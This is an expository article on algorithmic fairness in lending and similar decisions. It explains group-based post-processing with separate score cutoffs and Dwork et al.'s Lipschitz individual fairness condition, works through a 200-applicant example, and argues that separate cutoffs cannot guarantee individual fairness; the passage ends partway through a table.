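# Why Group-Based Post-Processing Cannot Enforce Individual Fairness

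## Group fairness and how separate cutoffs achieve it

Banks, courts, hospitals and colleges use statistical models to score people, then grant a loan, release or extra help to those whose scores fall on the right side of a cutoff. Algorithmic fairness studies whether such decisions treat people justly and how to fix them when they do not. Much of the field concerns protected attributes, which are group memberships, such as race and sex, that people fear will lead to unfair treatment. A model can serve one group worse than another even if nobody intended it. Deleting the protected attribute from the data rarely helps, because other features, such as postal code or first language, tend to reveal it.

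One popular way to make a model's decisions fairer is to leave the model and its scores unchanged but give each group its own cutoff, chosen to equalize acceptance rates or error rates across groups. This is called group-based post-processing because it happens after training and the rule uses only a person's score and group. It takes little effort and works on any model that outputs a score. If the goal is equal group rates, it is also very hard to improve on, in a sense that can be proved.

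Some notions of fairness apply to individuals rather than to group rates. Fairness through awareness requires that two people's chances of each outcome differ by no more than the distance between them under a similarity metric, a function that measures how alike two people are for the task at hand. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision for a person would have had the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different, with the causal effects of that difference carried through. Separate cutoffs cannot enforce (that is, guarantee) either notion. A particular pair of cutoffs may satisfy one by luck, or because the data obey some extra assumption, but the method does not ensure it.

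### A lender, a score and three criteria

A lender is deciding which loan applications to accept. A trained model gives each applicant a score R, and a higher score means a better predicted chance of repaying. Each applicant also has a protected attribute A, which for simplicity is either 0 or 1, splitting the applicants into group 0 and group 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default, and the decision Ŷ is 1 if the lender accepts. The lender knows R and A when deciding, but Y becomes known only later.

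The usual way to turn a score into a decision is to accept everyone at or above a threshold, or cutoff, t. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, shows that without a fairness constraint, using one cutoff for everybody maximizes profit if the score is an accurate probability of repayment. But if group 1 has fewer high scores, for whatever reason, fewer of its members get loans.

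Three criteria say what equal treatment of the groups might mean. Demographic parity (or statistical parity) asks for equal acceptance rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity asks for equal acceptance rates among the people who would repay:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds asks for that and also for equal acceptance rates among the people who would default:

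Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The true positive rate is the acceptance rate among good borrowers, and the false positive rate is the acceptance rate among would-be defaulters. Equal opportunity equalizes the true positive rate across groups, while equalized odds equalizes both rates.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro thought demographic parity was seriously flawed, and they repeated two complaints that Cynthia Dwork and others had made in 2012. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, which accepts exactly those who would repay, when repayment rates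 differ between the groups, whereas equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow one.

They allow it, but they require somebody to trust the label Y. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) worked with the records of an Ontario college that counted students as unsuccessful if they failed, but also if they ran out of money or transferred elsewhere. Any flaw in that label also affects a true positive rate computed from it.

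Another group criterion requires that the same share of accepted applicants repay in each group. Baumann and colleagues found that separate cutoffs are optimal for this too, but for some populations the most profitable rule sets a maximum score for one group instead of a minimum, so the lender accepts that group's least promising applicants and rejects its best. The group criteria conflict with one another except in highly constrained cases, so a decision maker generally has to choose among them.

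Anyone who knows the joint distribution of Y, A and the decision can check demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds without looking at income, debts or employment history. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and see a practical advantage in this, since companies seldom disclose how a score works. They also demonstrate a limitation by constructing two scenarios with different causal structures that no oblivious test can tell apart.

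### Two hundred applicants

In a simple example, 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from each group, and their scores range from 1 to 10.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Group 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 100 |

With a common cutoff of 7, the lender accepts 40 people from group 0 and 15 from group 1. If the lender keeps the cutoff at 7 for group 0 and lowers it to 5 for group 1, it accepts 40 from each group, and demographic parity holds exactly.

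Nobody in group 0 loses a loan in that repair, because the lender makes 25 additional loans. A lender with money for only 60 loans would have to give 30 to each group. A cutoff of 8 does this in group 0, but no whole-number cutoff works in group 1, where a cutoff of 6 accepts 25 people and a cutoff of 5 accepts 40. The lender could accept everyone in group 1 who scores 6 or higher and give each of the 15 people who score 5 a one-in-three chance, which yields 30 loans on average. Even the simplest criterion can therefore involve random decisions when many people share a score.

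The other two criteria depend on who would repay. Suppose that a person with a score of s has an s in 10 chance of repaying. Then about 55 people in group 0 and 41 in group 1 would repay, and the two rules perform as follows.

| Rule | Accepted, group 0 / group 1 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff of 7 | 40 / 15 | 61.8% / 30.0% | 13.3% / 4.7% |
| Cutoffs of 7 and 5 | 40 / 40 | 61.8% / 63.1% | 13.3% / 24.1% |

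Under the common cutoff, a good borrower in group 0 is twice as likely to get a loan as a good borrower in group 1. Separate cutoffs close nearly all of that gap, so the rule that achieves demographic parity also comes close to equal opportunity here, though it might not with other numbers. The rule does not achieve equalized odds, because a borrower who would default now has a 24.1% chance of a loan in group 1 and a 13.3% chance in group 0, a wider gap than before.

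### How the method finds its cutoffs

Hardt and colleagues consider only predictors that depend on the existing model's score R and the group A, possibly with some randomness added, which they call derived predictors. The designer needs data on scores, groups and true outcomes to know how the rates respond to each cutoff, but applying the predictor takes only the applicant's score and group. Two applicants who share both have the same chance of a loan, whatever else is in their files.

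Demographic parity is simple to achieve by ranking each group by score and accepting the same share from the top. The error-rate criteria are easier to explain with a graph. A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for every possible cutoff. As the cutoff drops from the top of the scale to the bottom, the curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the lender accepts nobody, to the top right corner, where the lender accepts everybody. The better the score predicts repayment in that group, the more the curve bulges toward the top left, while a score with no predictive value gives a straight diagonal line.

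Each group has its own curve, and the criteria compare points on these curves. Equal opportunity requires the groups' points to be at the same height, and equalized odds requires them to be the same point.

Equal opportunity is therefore the easy case. The lender chooses a true positive rate and uses the cutoff that achieves it in each group. If the score is continuous, such a cutoff always exists, so one fixed cutoff per group is enough. The lender's expected loss is a convex function of the true positive rate with a single minimum, so a simple numerical search finds the best rate. The scores in the table above are discrete, so matching group 0's 61.8% exactly would require the lender to accept people in group 1 at score 5 with a probability of about 93% instead of always.

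For equalized odds, fixed cutoffs work only where the curves cross. They may cross only at the two useless corners, or at a point that suits no lender. The lender can get around this by applying a low cutoff to some of a group's applicants, chosen by lot, and a high cutoff to the rest. The group's rates then fall on the straight line between the two corresponding points of its curve. By varying the cutoffs and the probability of getting each one, the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. The points available to every group are those under all the curves, and the best of these lie on the region's upper edge, which follows whichever curve is lowest.

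The resulting rule sets two cutoffs for each group. The lender rejects applicants below their group's lower cutoff, approves those above the upper one, and flips a biased coin for those in between.

For the two hundred applicants, keeping the cutoff of 5 for group 1 gives a true positive rate of 63.1% and a false positive rate of 24.1%. No single cutoff for group 0 matches both rates. At 7 its false positive rate is far too low, and at 6 its true positive rate is too high, at 72.7%. One rule that matches both rates to within a third of a percentage point accepts everyone in group 0 who scores 8 or higher, rejects everyone below 3, and gives everyone from 3 to 7 a 31% chance of acceptance. The score predicts repayment better in group 0 than in group 1, and this random selection removes that advantage.

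Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that implements the method, behaves the same way in practice. Its documentation gives an example in which a model predicts hospital readmission for diabetes patients. To equalize true positive rates between the sexes, the program flags every woman whose predicted risk exceeds 0.110 and flags those between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of 37.1%. For men the main cutoff is 0.104, and those below it are almost never flagged. When the program equalizes odds across racial groups, it also has to make some decisions at random, regardless of score. For Asian patients, whose curve lies above the others, it ignores the score 44.5% of the time and instead flags the patient with a probability of 51.1%. The documentation warns that this amounts to "leveling down", in which the better-served group does worse and the worse-served group does no better.

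Much of the randomness comes from requiring error rates to be exactly equal across groups. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) allow the rates to differ by a chosen amount and find the best rule by linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints. In the case they plot, allowing a difference of five percentage points removed the need for coin flips.

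### Why the method is hard to beat

Hardt and colleagues proved that, with a good enough score, using the whole application file and building fairness into the training from the start cannot produce a better rule than post-processing the score. Let X stand for everything in the file and let R* be the best possible score, meaning the true probability of repayment given X and A. Then for any way of counting losses and any oblivious criterion, some rule derived from R* and A alone satisfies the criterion and does at least as well as every rule that uses X and satisfies it.

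The short, elegant proof turns any rule that meets the criterion into a derived predictor. For each applicant, the new rule draws at random the file of someone else with the same score and group, applies the original rule to that file, and gives the applicant the resulting decision. Because R* already contains all the information in the file about repayment, the swap changes neither the lender's expected loss nor any rate that an oblivious criterion compares. The new rule is a derived predictor because it depends only on score, group and chance. But the proof relies on treating two people as interchangeable because they share a score and a group, which someone concerned with individuals might dispute.

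Real scores are not perfect, and the result degrades gracefully. The extra loss from starting with an actual score is at most 2√2 times the distance between that score and R*, where the distance is the largest gap between their distributions within any combination of group and outcome. (This form of the theorem assumes that losses are bounded.)

Post-processing is weakest when the score is far from the best possible. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends the optimality result to decisions with more than two outcomes and to cases where the decision maker has to estimate a person's group. It also cites earlier counterexamples in which the designer may use only a restricted family of models that doesn't include the best score. In such cases, a model trained with the fairness constraint built in can outperform one corrected afterward.

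To test how often that happens in practice, Cruz and Hardt (the same Hardt) trained more than 11,000 models on six datasets. Most of the tasks were built from US census surveys, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with race as the protected attribute. The methods they compared included some that alter the training data and some that alter the training itself. For each dataset, they took the model with the most accurate underlying scores, regardless of fairness, and then set separate cutoffs for each group at every level of tolerated disparity. The result matched or beat every other model they had trained, within the margin of statistical error.

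Cruz and Hardt attribute the improvements reported in many earlier papers to uneven comparisons. A new method would start from a better model, or would meet the fairness constraint only loosely while separate cutoffs had to meet it exactly. The evidence is strong for tabular data with large samples. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they say they offer nothing new on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

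### What it cost on credit scores

The original paper's example is dated, but it still illustrates most clearly what each criterion costs a lender. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850 and covered four racial groups (Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic). They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months as a defaulter. They assumed that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so a bad loan costs about four and a half times as much as turning away a good borrower. They then computed the most profitable lending rule under each criterion.

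| Requirement | Profit as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| None (most profitable cutoff for each group) | 100% |
| Race-blind (one cutoff for all) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost no profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage and reduced profit by 30%, while equal opportunity reduced profit by about 7%.

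Equalized odds cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because it held every group to the lowest curve. The scores predicted default best for white applicants, who were the majority. Equal opportunity lets the lender use the more accurate predictions where it has them, while equalized odds limits accuracy for every group to that of the group whose defaults are predicted worst. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the lender, who, unlike them, can pay for better data, though their argument assumes that such data are available to buy.

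*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) computes an equalized-odds rule for black and white applicants from the same 2003 data. Each group has two cutoffs, and applicants who score between them get a loan at random, with a probability of 50% for white applicants and 97.2% for black applicants.

These percentages come from a calculation on old scores, not from a lender applying the rules to real applicants. The outcome was default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan (18% against roughly 2% at the usual prime-rate cutoff). Hardt and colleagues chose it because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. The ranking of the criteria by cost is more informative than the size of each cost.

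### How it performs now

A decade later, the method is standard in fairness toolkits but a minority choice in some fields. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found that, of 267 papers on clinical AI that tried to reduce bias, 31 (11.6%) adjusted a model's outputs, while about two thirds changed the training. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid use disorder, recommends the method when an organization cannot retrain a model, such as one a hospital buys from a vendor.

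The guarantee of equal rates assumes that the true distribution of scores and outcomes is known. In practice, cutoffs have to be estimated from a sample and are then applied to new people. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (September 2026) tested how well estimated cutoffs work on new data. The study applied Fairlearn's version of the method to eight tasks from seven independent sources, covering areas such as criminal justice, lending, law school admissions, health care and education. Narla measured the gap in positive rates between the most and the least favored group before and after imposing demographic parity.

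Separate cutoffs narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and task where it was originally above 20 percentage points. On law school data, the results were very close to what the theory predicts, with one model's gap falling from 32.9 points to 1.1. Separate cutoffs widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally below 5 points. For farm loans, one model's gap rose from 0.9 points to 3.1.

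Most of the failures at the high end were measurement problems. The test data for the criminal justice task included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measured gap between the most and least favored groups depended on those few people. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank. The exception was a model that had nearly memorized its training data, so cutoffs chosen on those data did not work for new people. With cutoffs chosen on fresh records, its gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7. The method works when the initial gap is large, the groups are big enough to measure, and the designer sets the cutoffs on data the model has not seen.

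The near-fair cases are too few to support a rule, and they are explained at least in part by how rarely the model predicted default and how the software was set. Before the repair, the farm-loan model predicted default for about 2% of businesses, which left little room for any gap. The software was set to maximize a measure of accuracy that weights defaulters and repayers equally, and it raised the predicted default rate to between 16% and 19%.

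The same shift brought a consumer-loan model close to parity without helping poorer borrowers. The model had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterward the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, when 20% actually default. Narla did not run the comparison that would show how much of the rise came from the fairness constraint and how much from the change of accuracy measure. The same uncertainty applies to the study's accuracy losses, which ranged from almost nothing to 16 percentage points.

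McConvey and colleagues found a similar result in education. They built a stand-in for a vendor's closed model that predicts which new students will complete their program, trained it on the college's records, and tried six repairs on its outputs. One repair set separate cutoffs so that about half of each group would count as likely to succeed. This cut the gap in positive rates between domestic and international students from 16 points to about 3, nearly achieving demographic parity. But the true positive rate fell from 92.1% to 62.9% for domestic students and from 98.1% to 50.0% for international students, which doubled the gap that equal opportunity is meant to close. The college's advisers, who can reach perhaps 8% to 25% of students, would have received a list of more than half the intake. The researchers chose the 50% target, and a gentler one would have done less damage, but demographic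 parity does not require a gentler target.

In *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods of adjusting outputs and report that closing a gap on one protected attribute sometimes widened the gap on another that nobody had targeted. In another case, described in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the developers of a classifier for opioid misuse tried race-specific thresholds and then recalibration by race, but removed only part of the inequity.

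Using the method requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* lists this as a limitation, since the information may be missing or the law may not permit its use. The Fairlearn documentation adds that one might argue the rule constitutes disparate treatment under US anti-discrimination law, or direct discrimination under EU law, because it differs by group.

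## Fairness through awareness: treating similar people similarly

The group criteria compare averages, and averages can match while a decision maker treats particular people badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition on every pair of people instead. (Hardt went on to co-write the paper that introduced equalized odds.)

### Equal rates, unfair decisions

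Dwork and colleagues motivated the condition with three examples in which demographic parity holds and individuals still suffer a wrong.

"Fairness Through Awareness" gives an example, called reduced utility, in which a minority culture steers its most talented students toward science and engineering and its less talented ones toward finance, while the majority does the opposite. An employer who wants talent but knows only the majority's habits selects for finance. It hires from both groups at the same rate but picks less talented people from the minority. Nobody intends harm. Hiding group membership from the employer wouldn't help, because the same degree indicates different levels of talent in the two cultures.

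In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm does act with malice, selecting unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their failure. Among the 200 loan applicants, a lender could accept the 40 highest scorers in group 0 and the 40 lowest scorers in group 1. About 34 of the 40 borrowers from group 0 would repay, compared with 7 or 8 of the 40 from group 1, and the lender could cite the defaults as grounds for refusing group 1 in future. This lender would violate equal opportunity, a criterion introduced five years later, because few of the good borrowers in group 1 would get a loan. But equal opportunity also compares averages over whole groups.

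Subset targeting is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show an ad to equal shares of a protected group and of everyone else, but choose group members who are likely to want the product and outsiders who are very unlikely to. A click then strongly suggests that the person belongs to the protected group.

### The Lipschitz condition

A decision rule M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. For a loan, this comes down to one number, the chance of acceptance. To compare two such distributions P and Q, Dwork and colleagues mainly use the total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all outcomes o and halves the sum:

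D(P, Q) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. With only two outcomes, it is the difference between the two chances of acceptance, so 70% and 50% are 0.2 apart.

The other ingredient is the similarity metric d(x, y). The rule is fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call a function that obeys this kind of limit Lipschitz. Two people at distance 0 must have identical chances, but a lender may also treat very different people alike, so a rule that gives everybody the same chance satisfies the condition under any metric.

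For the two hundred applicants, a simple metric is the difference in scores divided by 9, d = |r − r′|/9, which puts scores of 1 and 10 at distance 1 and neighboring scores at distance 1/9. This metric ignores group membership and assumes that the score captures everything that makes two applicants alike. Anyone using it in practice would have to defend that assumption.

The condition explains why M has to involve chance. If a rule makes every decision with certainty, two people's distributions are either identical or at distance 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision. Applicants scoring 6 and 7 are only 1/9 apart, but a cutoff of 7 gives them chances of 0 and 1. Any other cutoff that separates applicants has the same problem, so the only rules without randomness that satisfy the condition here are to accept everyone or to reject everyone. With randomness, the chance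 of a loan can climb from 0 to 1 in nine equal steps. Two applicants with the same chance may still get different decisions, because the condition applies to their chances and not to the result of the draw.

Total variation never exceeds 1, so the metric's designer has to scale it to match, with distances near 0 for very similar people and near 1 for very dissimilar people. Dwork and colleagues also offer a version that uses the ratio of two people's chances instead of the difference and has no upper limit. That version generalizes differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the published answer to a database query.

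Some post-processing preserves individual fairness. If M satisfies the condition and a procedure then converts its outcomes using only the outcomes themselves, the combined rule also satisfies the condition, because such a procedure cannot increase the distance between two distributions. Separate cutoffs for each group lack this guarantee because they also depend on the person's group.

### Finding the best fair rule

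Many rules satisfy the condition, so the decision maker can choose among them. Dwork and colleagues let it state its interests as a loss function, which measures how undesirable each outcome for each person is to the decision maker. They then look for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition.

This is a linear programme, a problem whose goal and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, which here are the probabilities. The expected loss is a weighted sum of them, and for two outcomes each pair of people x and y adds two constraints, which together keep their chances within d(x, y) of each other. Computers solve such problems efficiently, in time that grows as a polynomial in the number of people and outcomes. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a trusted holder of the data does the calculation, so that nobody has to trust the company that wants the decisions.

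Suppose the lender breaks even on applicants with a 65% chance of repaying, and that a score of s again means an s in 10 chance of repaying. Without the Lipschitz condition, it would use a cutoff of 7. The best rule under the condition rejects everyone who scores 4 or less and accepts those who score 5 with probability 1/9. That probability rises by 1/9 per point, up to 6/9 for a score of 10. The lender accepts some people at 5 and 6 on whom it expects to lose money, because otherwise the condition would force it to accept fewer of the profitable applicants above them. Its expected profit is about half of what the cutoff would earn, and even the best applicants are rejected one time in three. The lender would lose less profit under a metric that put applicants further apart, so the result depends on the scale of d as well as on its ranking of who is closest to whom.

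### How large a group gap can remain

A condition on pairs also constrains groups. If every member of one group has a close counterpart in the other, a Lipschitz rule cannot treat the groups very differently on average. Dwork and colleagues made this exact using the earthmover distance. Each group's distribution is like a pile of earth of total weight 1, spread over the people or scores it contains. The work of moving earth is its weight times the distance it travels under d. The earthmover distance between the groups is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

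The theorem in "Fairness Through Awareness" requires d to be a metric, so the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. It also requires that no distance exceed 1. Then the largest gap in acceptance rates that any Lipschitz rule can leave between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them.

One half of the proof is a matching argument. Any way of moving the earth pairs up members of the two groups, and within each pair the chances differ by at most the distance between the two people. Averaging over the pairs shows that the gap between the groups cannot exceed the average distance moved, so the smallest possible average is an upper limit on the gap. The other half shows that some Lipschitz rule reaches this limit. Finding the most unequal Lipschitz rule is a linear programme. Finding the move with the smallest average distance is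 its dual, so the two problems have the same optimal value. Because distances are capped at 1, the numbers in the solution can serve as probabilities.

To apply this to the two hundred applicants, line up each group from lowest score to highest and match the applicants in order. In no pair does the member of group 1 have the higher score, so the average distance is just the difference between the groups' mean scores, 5.5 and 4.07. Dividing 1.43 by 9 gives 0.159. The lender can produce a gap of exactly this size by accepting each applicant with probability (r − 1)/9, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition with nothing to spare:

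| Rule | Acceptance rate, group 0 | Acceptance rate, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff of 7 (not Lipschitz) | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| Probability (r − 1)/9 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.159 |
| Lender's best Lipschitz rule | 0.233 | 0.108 | 0.126 |

Individual fairness therefore limits the gap in acceptance rates between the groups without closing it. Every Lipschitz rule under this metric leaves a smaller gap than the common cutoff does, but the lender's preferred rule still accepts members of group 0 at more than twice the rate of group 1.

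When the groups are far apart under the metric, the limit is too loose to protect them. Dwork and colleagues describe a protected group that makes up a tenth of the population. The metric, based on something like creditworthiness, splits everyone into two distant clusters. Nine tenths of the protected group fall into the weaker cluster, where they make up half of the members. An advertiser who wants to drive away the protected group can show the whole weaker cluster a hostile message. This treats similar people identically but drives away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues designed a separate procedure for such cases that imposes parity and keeps as much of the similarity condition as possible.

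### Who decides who is similar

All of these results take the metric as given. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to continual revision. Ideally, it would capture who is truly alike for the task, or otherwise society's best approximation of that. They conceded that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

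They also pointed out that institutions already use metrics without calling them metrics. Lenders compare credit scores, and colleges combine grades with test results, sometimes adding points for disadvantaged students. But Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, warn that credit scores may encode past discrimination, which a metric built on them would preserve. The same objection applies to the metric used for the two hundred applicants. Nine years after the original proposal, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, find that individual fairness is still less common than group criteria in deployed systems.

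Most later work tries to build the metric from human judgments, and much of it concerns which questions to ask. Few people can give an exact distance between two loan applicants, such as 0.37, so *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies mainly on an easier question: is person a more like b or more like c? The method picks one person as a reference point and uses the answers to sort everyone else by distance from that person. The human judge then supplies distances for a few people, and the method estimates the rest from those. It estimates the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from the reference point.

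This estimate can be too small but never too large, apart from a chosen margin of error. Underestimating is safe because a rule that satisfies the condition under shorter distances also satisfies it under the true ones. Sorting 200 applicants takes on the order of 1,500 easy questions, although they form 19,900 pairs. But two people equally far from the reference point look identical even if they differ greatly, so a good approximation needs several reference points. Ilvento's main results also assume that the arbiter has no explicit biases and never gives inconsistent answers, and that multiple arbiters would all agree.

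*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) reduces the task further. Experts say only which pairs of people are equally deserving, and their answers form a graph linking people who should get similar treatment. Mukherjee and colleagues give two methods for turning such judgments into a metric. Both start from numerical features and learn how much weight to give each direction of difference. The first takes groups of examples that should count as equivalent, such as a set of first names, finds the directions in which they vary, and ignores those directions. The second fits the weights to yes-or-no judgments on pairs. The first learns more from clean data, while the second handles disagreement between people better.

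The newest method of this type can handle mistaken answers to Ilvento's easy question. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, assume that people answer correctly more often when the difference in distance is larger, and prove that their algorithm then converges on the true metric as the number of people grows. They trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric, using artificial data and real records on employment, credit card default and diabetes. Measured fairness under the learned and the true metric differed by less than 1% in the results they highlight. However, they generated the "true" metric at random and simulated the answers, using hundreds of thousands of them for the artificial datasets of 120 people. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric that exists, but they cannot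 show that a panel of real experts has one.

### Whether people agree

Studies with human participants have had mixed results. Most use records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had 20 former jurors rate the risk posed by 200 defendants, and learned metrics from the ratings. The learned metrics were clearly better than plain geometric distance at predicting which defendants had the closer ratings, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. Participants also differed widely in how they acted on their own judgments. Some would have granted bail to none of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while one would have granted it to 76.5% of them.

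*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) uses people's judgments directly in training, without a metric. In its experiment, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 pairs of defendants and marked the pairs that deserved equal treatment. For each student, the algorithm then found the most accurate model that respected those choices. Some students' choices reduced accuracy very little. Others led to the worst possible trade-off, in which the only way to be fairer was to mix in random predictions. Among students who had marked about 16 pairs, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points, so the loss of accuracy depended heavily on which pairs a student chose. These students had no stake in the outcome, and defendants or victims might choose differently.

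In the original definition, d(x, y) both measures how alike two people are and limits how much their chances of an outcome may differ. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked people about these separately. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, without seeing the defendants' race. Their agreement was 0.55 for the black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another 60 respondents judged whether gaps in risk scores between similar defendants were acceptable. The typical limit was 0.039 among black respondents and 0.063 among white ones, though Shah does not regard this difference as established. Agreement was lower on this question, at about 0.4.

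Shah also found a way to pass the test without changing any decisions. Moving every score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5 reduced the rate of unacceptable gaps from 22% to zero, but every decision at a cutoff of 0.5 stayed the same. The condition has to apply to the decisions people receive, as it does in the original definition, because applying it to scores alone guarantees very little.

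### Guarantees from incomplete judgments

No panel can judge every pair in a large population, and a rule that treats all sampled pairs fairly may fail on new ones. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) showed that the exact condition does not carry over from a training set to the population. Their weaker version, which allows violations for a small share of random pairs, does carry over. Kim and colleagues assumed that the metric is known only for a small random sample of pairs, and required that similar subpopulations get similar treatment on average. Their guarantee covers every subpopulation in a large collection fixed in advance, such as those that a few yes-or-no features can define. This is much finer than comparing two demographic groups, but it does not protect each individual.

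Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, try to fill in the missing judgments for networks, such as those linking users to the content they view. They found that earlier methods for networks all assumed complete knowledge of who is similar. Their method trains a model on the known similar pairs, uses the result to predict more, and repeats. It improved individual fairness on six real networks with little loss of accuracy, but the added pairs are guesses, so it can't guarantee the improvement for any particular person.

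More data will not settle how to compare people across groups. Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could supply many of the distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups might need human insight. Shah's metrics compare defendants only within their own population, so a rule could satisfy both metrics while giving everyone in one population a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. Ruling that out takes a further moral judgment about which members of one group count as similar to which members of the other.

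## Why separate cutoffs violate the similarity condition

A lender who sets separate cutoffs also decides how members of one group fare against members of the other who have the same score. No similarity metric enters that calculation, so nothing keeps the difference in treatment within the limit that the Lipschitz condition sets. The argument that the lender will exceed the limit has four premises:

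1. A group-based rule uses only score and group, so everyone in group a with score r has the same chance of acceptance, pₐ(r).
2. To equalize the groups' rates, the rule gives some score r different chances in the two groups, so p₀(r) ≠ p₁(r).
3. Some person x in group 0 and some person y in group 1 both have that score and are alike for the task. More exactly, d(x, y) is smaller than the difference between p₀(r) and p₁(r).
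4. The Lipschitz condition requires the chances of x and y to differ by no more than d(x, y).

It follows that the rule violates the Lipschitz condition.

Premises 1 and 4 only restate definitions. Premise 2 can fail, because a single rule for both groups sometimes equalizes the rates. Premise 3 depends on the metric. Under the score metric, |r − r′|/9, people with the same score are at distance 0, so premise 3 holds wherever both groups have members at the affected score. Defending separate cutoffs therefore requires a metric that puts those people far apart.

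Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a short version of this argument for the case of demographic parity. They consider the adjustment that equalizes the groups while changing the original predictions as little as possible, and note that it must turn the same prediction into different values for the two groups. They measure distance between predictions, so two people with the same prediction are at distance zero, and the similarity condition requires their adjusted values to be equal. Multiplying every distance by a large constant doesn't relax this requirement, because any multiple of zero is zero. Their version assumes that people with equal predictions are alike, an assumption made explicit in Premise 3.

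### The gap, the cliff and the blind spot

Of the two hundred applicants, the lender refuses the 20 in group 0 who score 5 or 6 and accepts the 25 in group 1 with the same scores, because the cutoff is 7 for group 0 and 5 for group 1. Each of these 45 people has at least ten counterparts in the other group with the same score and the opposite decision. Together they form 250 pairs at distance 0 in which one person's chance of a loan is 0 and the other's is 1, which is the largest possible violation.

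Any hard cutoff creates a cliff, a jump from refusal to acceptance between neighboring scores that are only 1/9 apart. In this example, the cliff falls between scores 6 and 7 in group 0 and between scores 4 and 5 in group 1.

| Rule | Pairs with equal scores and opposite decisions | Pairs one point apart with opposite decisions | All pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff of 7 | 0 | 300 | 7,675 |
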